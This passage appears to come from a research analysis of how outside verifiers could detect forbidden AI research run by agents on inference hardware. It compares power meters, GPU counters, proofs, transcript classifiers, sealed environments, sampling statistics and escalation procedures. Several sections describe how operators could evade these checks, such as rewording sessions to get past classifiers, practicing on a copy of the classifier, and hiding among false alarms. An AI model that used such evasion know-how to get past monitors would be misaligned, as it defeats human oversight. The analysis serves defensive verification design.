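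With tight limits, the test might also expose many small training runs, though its designers make the claim only for frontier training. If a model needs 10^11 operations per token, a million-token request takes about 10^17 operations. Half of Barnett's innovations took less than 10^21 operations, but an experiment of that size would still need 10,000 times more than the request. Cutting the experiment into steps would not help much, since even a model with 100 million weights has a training state of about 1.2 gigabytes, or 600 times the input of the million-token request. The test would expose a retailer training a sales forecaster in the same way. Experiments that only test an existing model would pass because they consist of separate questions and answers. The few forward and backward passes that were enough to test some of the innovations that needed the least compute would also go undetected.

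### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let an operator prove that a particular model produced a particular token without revealing the weights. In experiments with very small models, producing the proof took more than a million times as long as running the model. At that rate, an operator using 0.1% of its computing power for proofs could prove one token in a billion, which may be enough if the verifier chooses the tokens at random. Long prompts take more computation to prove, although *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes recent systems that prove a whole generated sequence at once instead of proving the growing context again for every token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) extends sampled proofs to models with 70 billion weights, but notes that proving a standardized rerun is not evidence that the original run took place. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let customers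 confirm that they got the advertised model without learning even its size. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, dispute the view that such proofs are impractical for the largest training runs. These systems all address which computation took place, so a proof about a research agent's session would look the same as one about a customer's.

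### Classifiers that read the work

Once the verifier has a true record, it can check what the work was for. Scher proposes running classifiers over the content of all inference, including prompts, tool calls and outputs. Such a classifier would probably be a language model that takes a transcript and a written definition of restricted research and outputs whether the transcript fits that definition.

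The tool calls may be the most informative part of a transcript. They contain the commands that launch a training job, the names of datasets, and the code the agent has changed. The results return as text in the next prompt. The transcript therefore shows an experiment even if it ran in another building, where the first site's sensors could not detect it.

Agent traffic also suits sampling because the agent's software resends the session's history with each call. A verifier who samples one late call therefore gets most of the session. In Zhu and colleagues' trace, about 90% of sessions never had their history summarized, so the last prompt in each contained everything from the first request onward.

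According to Scher, companies could easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but proving to outside inspectors that the screening covers everything would be much harder. A company can leave some traffic out. The hashed record would help because the verifier could choose the sample and run its own classifier, and the operator could not drop a session from the record afterwards. But it would help only for chips behind a tap. Scher notes that inference needs relatively few chips, so the verifier could be confident only if nearly all the relevant clusters were monitored.

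In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya calls running permitted models for forbidden uses the most challenging violation to detect. He argues that a system able to detect it could also detect forbidden models and hidden training. He therefore wants the record to identify every forward pass and to include the input and output text, which is the most meaningful evidence. His examples of forbidden uses are influence campaigns, fraud, and help with weapons, which are easier to recognize than AI research. An agent planning a fraud produces text that is suspicious in itself, whereas an agent improving an optimizer produces ordinary code.

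No one appears to have published a measurement of how accurately a classifier can pick AI research out of mixed agent traffic. The best evidence that models can label such work comes from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads, based on ratings by Anthropic's models. OpenAI similarly sorted its researchers' agent use into stages of research. Evidently, a model with access to the records can sort large numbers of research tasks by a written standard.

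Producing the index was easier than a verifier's task would be. Anthropic already knew that the work was its own AI research, so the models had to judge who was leading it but did not have to separate it from the work of thousands of software companies. No one had a reason to mislead the models, but an operator under a limit would. A proper test would mix transcripts from a company's research teams with transcripts from customers, including customers who build models, and compare the classifier's labels with what the people who requested the work say it was for. Only the companies have both sets of transcripts.

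Users or operators can also word restricted work so that it looks permitted. Scher compares this to the jailbreaks that get past companies' existing classifiers.

### Borderline cases

A classifier can only apply a definition of restricted research, so how it labels three common kinds of work depends largely on what that definition covers.

Suppose an insurer asks a coding agent to fine-tune an open model with 7 billion weights to sort claims letters. The transcript contains a training script, a series of learning rates and a table of scores. This work is AI R&D under the Georgetown definition, because it improves the capabilities of an AI system, but not under a rule aimed at frontier capabilities. A classifier reading the transcript could easily identify the model's size, but size is a poor guide because half of the innovations in Barnett's catalog needed so little hardware. A better test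 is whether the agent is applying a known method to the insurer's letters or comparing a new method with a standard one. Scher's proposed review of large training runs relies on much the same distinction. Applying this test requires detailed knowledge of the field, and the classifier might mistake a method that one company has used privately for years for a new discovery.

An evaluation suite is harder to classify. An agent writes 500 test questions, runs a model on them and tabulates the scores. A bank might want this to choose between models on the market, while a research team might want it to decide which of ten training variants to keep. In both cases each call consists of a question and an answer, so a reviewer can't tell the two uses apart by reading a single call.

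Recomputation helps with the second step here by identifying the weights that produced each answer. One of Cankaya's example rules would have developers commit to a hash of every version of a model during training. A verifier could then see that ten unreleased versions had answered the same 500 questions, without seeing any of the weights. The bank's questions, by contrast, would go to models that anyone can buy.

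A safety team testing unreleased model versions for dangerous abilities would produce the same pattern as the research team. A limit that leaves room for safety work, as the Institute for Progress wants, would have to permit these tests. The classifier could look at what the questions are about, but either team might ask about writing exploits or designing experiments, and the company may use a safety result to adjust its next training run.

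GPU code raises the same problem as the matrix routines. Reading the session can show that the work was AI research if the agent opened a file from the operator's training software or a message mentioned the next model. Without such a clue, a classifier that must answer yes or no would be guessing, so it should be able to report that it can't tell. The verifier would then have to go back to account records or find out where the faster routine ended up.

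The draft agreement that Scher uses as his framework offers a way to handle such cases by distinguishing banned research from controlled research, which remains legal under monitoring. An agreement could put all work on fast matrix code into the controlled category and require advance registration. The operator's project would then be on file, and an unregistered session would be a violation whatever its purpose. But the forecaster would also have to register, along with every other company that writes GPU code, so the rule would apply much more broadly than one based on purpose.

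### Secrets and sealed environments

Reading a sample exposes unpublished research ideas, customers' source code and any personal information users have typed. The hashed record creates a further privacy risk because the operator must keep the message behind each hash for as long as the agreement requires, or the hash is useless. Some customers will want their data deleted after use. If the operator complies, the verifier will sample hashes whose messages no longer exist, and an operator hiding research could claim that its missing messages were deleted customer data.

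Cankaya proposes that the plaintext never leave the data center, even encrypted. The operator would feed the sampled messages into a secure on-site environment with no network connection. The environment would release only a finding in a format both sides had agreed on in advance. Since neither side would trust the other's computers, several simple machines from different suppliers would repeat the security-critical calculations and compare results.

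A classifier could run inside such an environment. Both sides would first inspect the classifier and record its hash. The verifier would then pick a sample, and the operator would enter the messages. The environment would recalculate the messages' hashes and compare them with the ones from the taps to prove that the messages are the originals. It would then run the classifier, output a label for each session, perhaps "restricted", "permitted" or "unclear", and erase the text.

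Even a label can reveal sensitive information. Scher suggests an AI code reviewer that outputs only findings relevant to compliance, such as that some code implements a novel training algorithm. A rival government would be interested to learn that such an algorithm exists. Inspecting the classifier also creates a risk for the verifier. Cankaya observes that an operator can test attacks in secret on a replica of the verification system, and an operator with a copy of the classifier could likewise practice evading it. Choosing the sample at random does not help if the operator has reworded everything to get past the classifier.

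*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines another kind of sealed environment, which is already on sale. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are protected areas of a chip where programs run out of reach of the machine's owner. The chip encrypts the program's memory and signs a hash of the software it started, so a remote user can check which software is running. Apple, Google and WhatsApp use such systems to offer AI features whose prompts the company cannot read.

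Gloria Z suggests that TEEs could instead help governance. If every inference run had to pass through approved filters and logging inside a TEE, the rule would cover all sessions without anyone having to read users' chats. Companies also have a commercial reason to make the technology work, since customers pay for privacy. Proving full coverage, which Scher identifies as a large difficulty, would then require only checking signatures, provided the verifier knew about every chip.

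The signature shows only which software started, so someone still has to check that the software does what it should. A TEE also protects only what stays inside it. In one of Gloria Z's examples, a person runs an agent in a TEE for privacy, but the agent sends its prompts to Claude, so Anthropic can read them. Frontier models are too large for a single TEE. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot adequately inspect the hardware. Cankaya declines to rely on TEEs between rival states because each side would have to believe that the other's chip companies could resist their own government.

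False alarms are a problem for any sealed system. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, objects that AI inspectors would raise so many false alarms that a cheating operator could persuade the verifier to disregard them. Cankaya accepts that an alarm alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a random hardware error or a misjudged borderline case. He wants the two sides to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the cause is clear. For a mismatched hash, the operator might disclose a hardware log. For a session labeled as AI research, it would have to disclose the session itself, so an honest operator could show it hadn't cheated only by giving up the secrecy that the sealed environment is meant to protect.

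## Combining the signals and deciding when to investigate

No single signal shows that an inference server is doing AI research, so a verifier has to combine several. The table compares the signals on the three tests. Its row on total site power uses simulations from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

| Signal | Training or inference | Agents or chat | AI research or other agent work | Strongest evidence | Ease and cost of spoofing | Intrusiveness |
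|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in GPU counters | Good | Untested | Expected: none | Rahman and Tajdari classified 98.2% of windows correctly | Easy to falsify for an operator that controls its machines; disguises slow training but cost research agents nothing | Low |
| Current probe on each GPU | Good | Untested | Expected: none | Kimpson's monitor caught all 188 hidden training episodes | Hard to falsify; disguises cost 28–69% of training speed | High; needs access to servers and might expose text |
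| Total power of a rack or site | Good for one dominant run | Weak when many sessions share servers | None | Kimpson and colleagues caught at least 87% of disguised runs within a day, in simulation | Hard to falsify; the best disguise needed 93–267% more compute | Low |
| Timed puzzles and memory tests | Poor; they show whether a chip is busy | None | None | Language models running alongside delayed the answers | Easy if a spare GPU can answer | Moderate; they take up chip time |
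| Traffic between racks | Good for large runs | Weak | None | Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured 2–3 GB a second for fine-tuning and about 10 KB for text generation | Easy in software, hard with a limiter in the cable; cost at frontier scale unknown | Moderate; may need rewiring |
| Packet sizes and timing | Untested | Some | Weak | Pouryousef and colleagues identified a team's kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy | Easy and cheap | High; reveals customers' topics |
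| Scheduler and account records | Good if honest | Good if honest | Best link between agents and experiments | No published test | Easy and cheap, unless an outsider holds a matching copy | Moderate |
| Token totals | None | None | An upper limit only | Calculations, no measurements | Easy and cheap | Low |
| Recomputing a sample | Strong in principle | None | None | Reuter and colleagues argue that frontier training could not pass their limits | Hard once the traffic is on record; research agents need no disguise | Low on the operator's chips, high on the verifier's |
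| Reading a sample | Good | Good | Good where the text shows the purpose | No published error rates for AI research | Possible and cheap, by rewording | Very high |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Good | Good | Can establish purpose | Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness unclear | Depends on staff keeping quiet | High for staff |

The signals that are hardest to fake contain no information about a workload's purpose, while those that can reveal it depend on the operator's honesty, its staff's willingness to talk, or access to private text.

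### Why most flags would be false

Suppose a data center runs 10,000 workloads, of which 1% are forbidden. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught 98.9% of training windows and had a false positive rate of 3.06%. If the same rates held for whole workloads, it would flag about 99 of the 100 forbidden workloads and about 303 of the 9,900 permitted ones. The verifier would have to investigate about 402 flags, roughly three quarters of them false.

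In the laboratory, 97.4% of the same classifier's flags were correct. The difference arises because 867 of the 1,404 laboratory runs were training, which left few permitted workloads to flag by mistake. If only one workload in a thousand were forbidden, about 3% of the flags would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flags to be correct when 1% of workloads are forbidden.

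These rates apply to 30-second windows, and an hour-long workload contains 120 of them. If errors were independent, a verifier that flagged any workload with one suspicious window would flag 98% of the permitted ones. A monitor therefore needs a rule for combining windows. Kimpson's monitor raises an alarm only when at least three of five consecutive windows look suspicious. If each permitted window had an independent 5% chance of looking suspicious, this would happen about 0.12% of the time. Kimpson's windows overlap, so their errors are not independent and the actual reduction in false alarms is smaller. Still, rules ranging from two of three to five of five all caught every hidden episode, with few false alarms.

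These rates are all for detecting training. A research agent on an inference chip does no training, so a detector of research agents would probably do worse, though nobody has measured by how much. If it caught 80% of the forbidden workloads and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would raise 80 correct flags and 990 false ones across the 10,000 workloads, so about one flag in 13 would be correct.

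### How much a random sample can reveal

A verifier can run counters on every chip, but reading every request would be too intrusive and expensive, so it has to sample. Let p be the share of requests that are forbidden, and r the share of those that the content check recognizes when it reads them. The chance that n random requests produce at least one hit is

1 − (1 − pr)^n

If 0.1% of requests are forbidden and the check catches 90% of those it reads, about 3,300 random requests give a 95% chance of at least one hit. This number does not depend on the size of the data center. Cankaya's reference fleet of 200,000 GPUs handles about 17 billion requests a day, so 3,300 would be one in five million of a day's requests.

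But on that fleet, 0.1% is 17 million requests a day, or more than 200,000 agent sessions of the average length in Zhu and colleagues' trace. A verifier might want to detect much smaller amounts, and detecting one forbidden request in a million would take a sample of about 3.3 million requests.

The check will also flag permitted requests. With a 1% false positive rate, the sample of 3,300 would contain about 33 false flags and an average of three real hits. The verifier could not tell from the number of flags whether any were real. An honest site would have 1% of its sample flagged and the dishonest one 1.09%, and no verifier would know its classifier's error rate that precisely, so it would have to check each flag individually. In the one-in-a-million search, the real hits would still average three, but there would be about 33,000 false flags. The false positive rate therefore limits how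 small a violation the verifier can find, even if reading each request takes few resources.

Checks with a definite answer avoid this problem. Cankaya calculates that if 3,000 random checks find no fault, the verifier can be 95% confident that faults affect less than 0.1% of the records. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes choosing outputs at random and requiring the operator to show that a permitted computation predicts them well. The better the prediction, the less smuggled data the output can contain. A research agent running on a permitted model would pass both this check and recomputation.

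Sampling individual requests makes long agent sessions easy to find. A session with 200 calls is 200 times as likely to appear in the sample as a chat with one. Splitting the session into shorter ones would barely change the number of calls, but each prompt would show the verifier less of the history.

### When a second signal helps

Suppose two detectors with the same error rates as Rahman and Tajdari's examine the 10,000 workloads, and their errors are independent. If the verifier acts only when both flag a workload, it still catches about 98 of the 100 forbidden workloads, while the false flags fall from 303 to about nine, so more than 90% of the remaining flags are correct.

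Detectors that measure different things can still give false alarms on the same workload. Prompt reading, for example, can resemble training in both arithmetic intensity and supply current. A server that spends much of its time reading agents' prompts might therefore trigger both kinds of test, in which case requiring them to agree would not prevent a false alarm.

Requiring agreement also makes evasion easier, since the operator has to fool only one of the detectors. Rahman and Tajdari, by contrast, argue for layers because they expect an evader to have to defeat monitoring of the device, the cluster and the facility at the same time, which makes evasion harder. That holds if a flag from any layer is enough to trigger a response, but false alarms then add up too, rising from 303 to nearly 600 with two detectors. Neither rule both reduces false alarms and makes evasion harder. A reasonable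 compromise is to use the signals that are easiest to collect to choose most cases for closer checking, and to pick some at random, so that a workload that fools all of those signals still has some chance of being checked closely.

Combining signals adds little when one disguise defeats several of them. If a shell customer buys agent sessions for the operator's own research, the counters, current measurements, network traffic, scheduler records, bills and recomputed outputs can all be accurate. They will all be consistent with agents working for that customer, which may falsely reassure the verifier. Moving the experiments to another site removes the evidence of training from the counters, current measurements, network traffic and scheduler records at once.

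Baker and colleagues describe their six verification layers as largely independent and think each, fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. Three rely on hardware and three on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues had in mind rules on models, data and code at the scale of thousands of chips running for months. For a rule about purpose, the hardware layers would tend to fail together, and the useful independence is between the hardware layers and the human ones. Staff can say what the work was for. But whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and interviews depend on how well staff lie. AI agents also reduce the number of people a secret project needs.

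In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues also assume that every verification tool is imperfect and that verifiers often have to combine them. They judge that rules on data center computations can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. A limit that depended on a computation's purpose would be harder to verify.

### When repeating a check helps

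A verifier can also combine evidence over time. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter on a whole site. In a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing, which draws a lot of power, and exchanging results, which draws less. This rhythm drifts as hardware slows down or heats up, and their detector tracks the drift. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate.

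Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector, hiding training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs while falsely flagging 0.1% of the others. The disguise didn't reduce the number of training steps per hour, but the model learned less from each step. In small-scale tests, reaching the same result took 93–267% more compute.

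A day contains 288 five-minute recordings. If each had an independent 27% chance of detecting a run, practically no run would go undetected for a day, yet up to 13% did. Presumably some runs were hard to detect all day, so further recordings mostly missed them too. Measuring something different would help more than repeating the same measurement.

A verifier can learn little about research programs from the simulation. One job accounted for 90% of the site's peak AI power, and the detector had to classify it as training or inference. Several small training and fine-tuning runs, the kind of experiment that research agents launch, were in the background in both cases and so counted as normal. Other loads with a similar rhythm also set off the detector.

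### Hiding among the false alarms

Commenters on Cankaya's paper warned that an operator could hide its violations among frequent false alarms until the verifier got used to dismissing them. The operator could also cause extra alarms on purpose by running permitted jobs that look suspicious.

The tactic works well against a verifier that dismisses flags in bulk, but less well against one that picks a few at random and investigates each until it has an answer. If the verifier picked 11 of the 402 flags in the first calculation, it would have about a 96% chance of including a real violation. With the weaker detector assumed for research agents, it would need to investigate nearly 40 flags to have a 95% chance. A research program that runs for months would face a new draw every week. Even if each draw had only an even chance of finding a violation, the program would escape ten in a row about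 one time in a thousand, unless the misses had a common cause.

Keeping the timing of checks secret stops the operator from pausing its research during them. Harack and colleagues similarly recommend making the infrastructure transparent but keeping the test content secret. Cankaya points out that a verifier can also reanalyze stored records with newer software, so an operator that has learned to fool the current classifier can't be sure of fooling later ones.

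Deliberate noise needs a different remedy. In Cankaya's design, a sealed environment that fails on purpose could leak one bit of information to the verifier each time, so the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate. They could also agree on how many unexplained flags a site may raise, whatever the cause, before it faces closer checks, which would give the operator a reason to keep false alarms down. But the limit would depend on calibration, so an operator could raise it by running odd workloads during calibration.

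These measures make hiding harder, but they don't fully answer the objection. Cankaya's case for deterrence relies on the cryptographic concept of a covert adversary, which wants to cheat without being caught. Such an adversary has to stay hidden every time, and it will hold back if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. This argument works only if being flagged counts as being caught. That is true when the operator cannot produce the message behind a recorded hash, because the violation is clear. But if a classifier labels a session on matrix routines as AI research, the operator can dispute the label indefinitely. The objection is therefore stronger for research agents than for hidden training.

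### The order of escalation

A verifier can limit both cost and intrusion by starting with the checks that reveal the least and moving to more revealing ones only when a case remains open. Suppose an account in the name of a small software company runs 400 agents day and night in a declared data center.

The operator's records are checked first because they already exist. They can show whether the company pays its bills, how long it has been a customer, and whether its account also submits training jobs. This check will rule out many heavy users, for example those that sell a well-known product and whose own records match the operator's. The records cannot show who ultimately controls the company.

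The verifier can then check the declaration against readings from the counters and any probes and network meters. If the operator declared the chips inference-only and the readings show training, it has broken its declaration, whatever the training was for. If the readings match the declaration, the verifier has ruled out some hidden experiments on those chips but has learned nothing about the purpose of the 400 agents.

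Sampled content can settle the clear cases. Under Cankaya's procedure, an operator fails immediately if its message is missing or doesn't match its hash. An investigation starts if recomputation gives a different output or the two sides' computers disagree. Otherwise, a classifier reads the text. The text leaves little doubt about a session that edits the training code for an unreleased model or one that fixes a payroll program, but it doesn't settle whether work on the matrix routine is AI research.

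Cankaya cites an early version of such an inspector, a language model that gives a verdict, a confidence level and the signals behind the verdict. It distinguished training from inference and estimated model size from chip readings, but it has not been tested on identifying a workload's purpose. Another system he cites lets an AI auditor read private files but return only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so it can answer "unsure" in a case like the matrix routine.

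The verifier can question the operator about what the text leaves unclear, such as who requested the routine, where the result went, and whether anyone registered the project. It can compare the answers with the customer's copy of the contract and interview the engineers separately. Some operators will refuse to answer. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a procedural violation and presume from it that the operator is breaking the underlying rule, as nuclear non-proliferation does. The verifier could then close a case without proving what the agents were used for.

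A site visit can settle physical facts, such as whether the building contains unlisted chips, whether a cable bypasses the network taps, and whether someone has tampered with a meter. Inspectors can also speak to staff in person and look for the faster routine in the code of current training runs. They can't determine the purpose of a session that ended months ago if nobody recorded it, and they may see secrets unrelated to the case. A visit should therefore follow the other steps, unless records are disappearing or a meter has stopped reporting.

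Escalation could remove most of the false flags among the 402 in the calculation. Suppose checking the records clears 80% of the false flags and wrongly clears 10% of the real ones, and reading the content clears the same shares of what remains. About 12 of the 303 false flags and 80 of the 99 real ones would be left. The operator would then have to answer questions about 92 cases, 87% of them real. The 80% and 10% are assumptions, and the result also requires the two steps to make different mistakes, whereas a shell customer with a plausible contract would pass the records step every time.

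Cankaya wants every investigation to end with a finding of technical error or malice, and he cites the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence. Research agents add a third possibility: both sides agree on what happened but disagree about whether it counts as restricted research. More inspection would not resolve that, so the parties would need someone to rule on the definition. The classifier should then incorporate the ruling so that the same dispute doesn't recur.

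### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of research agents and customer coding agents running on the same model, so most of the table's guidance on telling them apart is based on reasoning rather than direct comparison. An experiment could test it by running both kinds of agent on one cluster with the same open-weight model and serving software, so that neither the weights nor the software would reveal which kind was running.

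The sessions would fall into four groups:

- research agents that design and run experiments on language models;
- customer agents doing ordinary programming;
- customer agents doing machine learning for other industries, such as the retailer's sales forecasts;
- pairs of sessions with the same code and the same task but different purposes, like the two matrix routines.

A detector that separates only the first two groups may have learned to recognize machine learning work. Testing it on the third group would reveal this, and testing it on the fourth would show whether the signals reflect purpose at all. Both research and customer sessions should use several agent programs, or the detector might learn to recognize the program.

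The person commissioning each session would first record who will use the result and how. Reviewers would then label the transcripts using a written definition of restricted research, without seeing those notes. Their error rate would measure how often the transcript is not enough to determine the session's purpose, and a classifier reading the same text could hardly do better.

The researchers would record every signal for every session, including counters, supply current, network traffic, gateway and scheduler logs, and the text. This would show how accurate each signal is and whether the signals' errors coincide, which determines how much layering them helps. The researchers would record some sessions alone and others in batches shared by dozens of users, with research making up half, a tenth and finally a hundredth of the traffic. Instrumented hardware is available, since both Gargiulo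 and Kulp and Kimpson used a GPU hosted by the hardware firm Amodo.

The researchers would hold out whole tasks, agent programs and customers for the test. They would also need to check for accidental clues by testing whether a classifier could separate two arbitrary halves of the customer sessions. If it could, something irrelevant, such as the recording date, would be leaking into the data.

As in the earlier calculations, about 3,000 independent customer sessions without a false alarm would put the false positive rate below 0.1%. That number is attainable, since Zhu and colleagues collected more, but sessions by the same person are not independent. With 300 research sessions, a measured detection rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Anthropic's nine-agent demonstration cost roughly $22.50 per agent-hour. At that rate, 300 research sessions of four hours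 each would cost about $27,000, not counting the customer sessions or the instruments.

A team of informed evaders would then receive the detector and its training data, and would have to complete the same research tasks without being detected. The experiment would measure how much extra time and how many extra tokens they used, and how much the quality of their results fell. Published tests of disguised training measure how much training slows down, but for a research agent a better measure is how much less research it completes per dollar. The defenders would retrain the detector on these attempts and then face a second team whose methods they had not seen, much as Rahman and Tajdari tested their classifier on unfamiliar disguises. The report could give detection rates and the evaders' losses for each class of disguise without publishing the methods.

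The researchers should decide in advance what would count as a useful result. A detector that caught half of the research sessions while flagging 1% of the others would be a reasonable first screen, because about a third of its flags would be correct if research made up 1% of sessions. On the paired tasks, signals from the inference chips should do no better than chance. If they do better, the researchers should first look for a flaw in the experiment.

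Even a careful version would overstate how well records and interviews work, because its volunteers would label their sessions honestly, with no contract or technological lead to lose by telling the truth. An operator hiding research would control many of the labels and have a strong incentive to falsify them.
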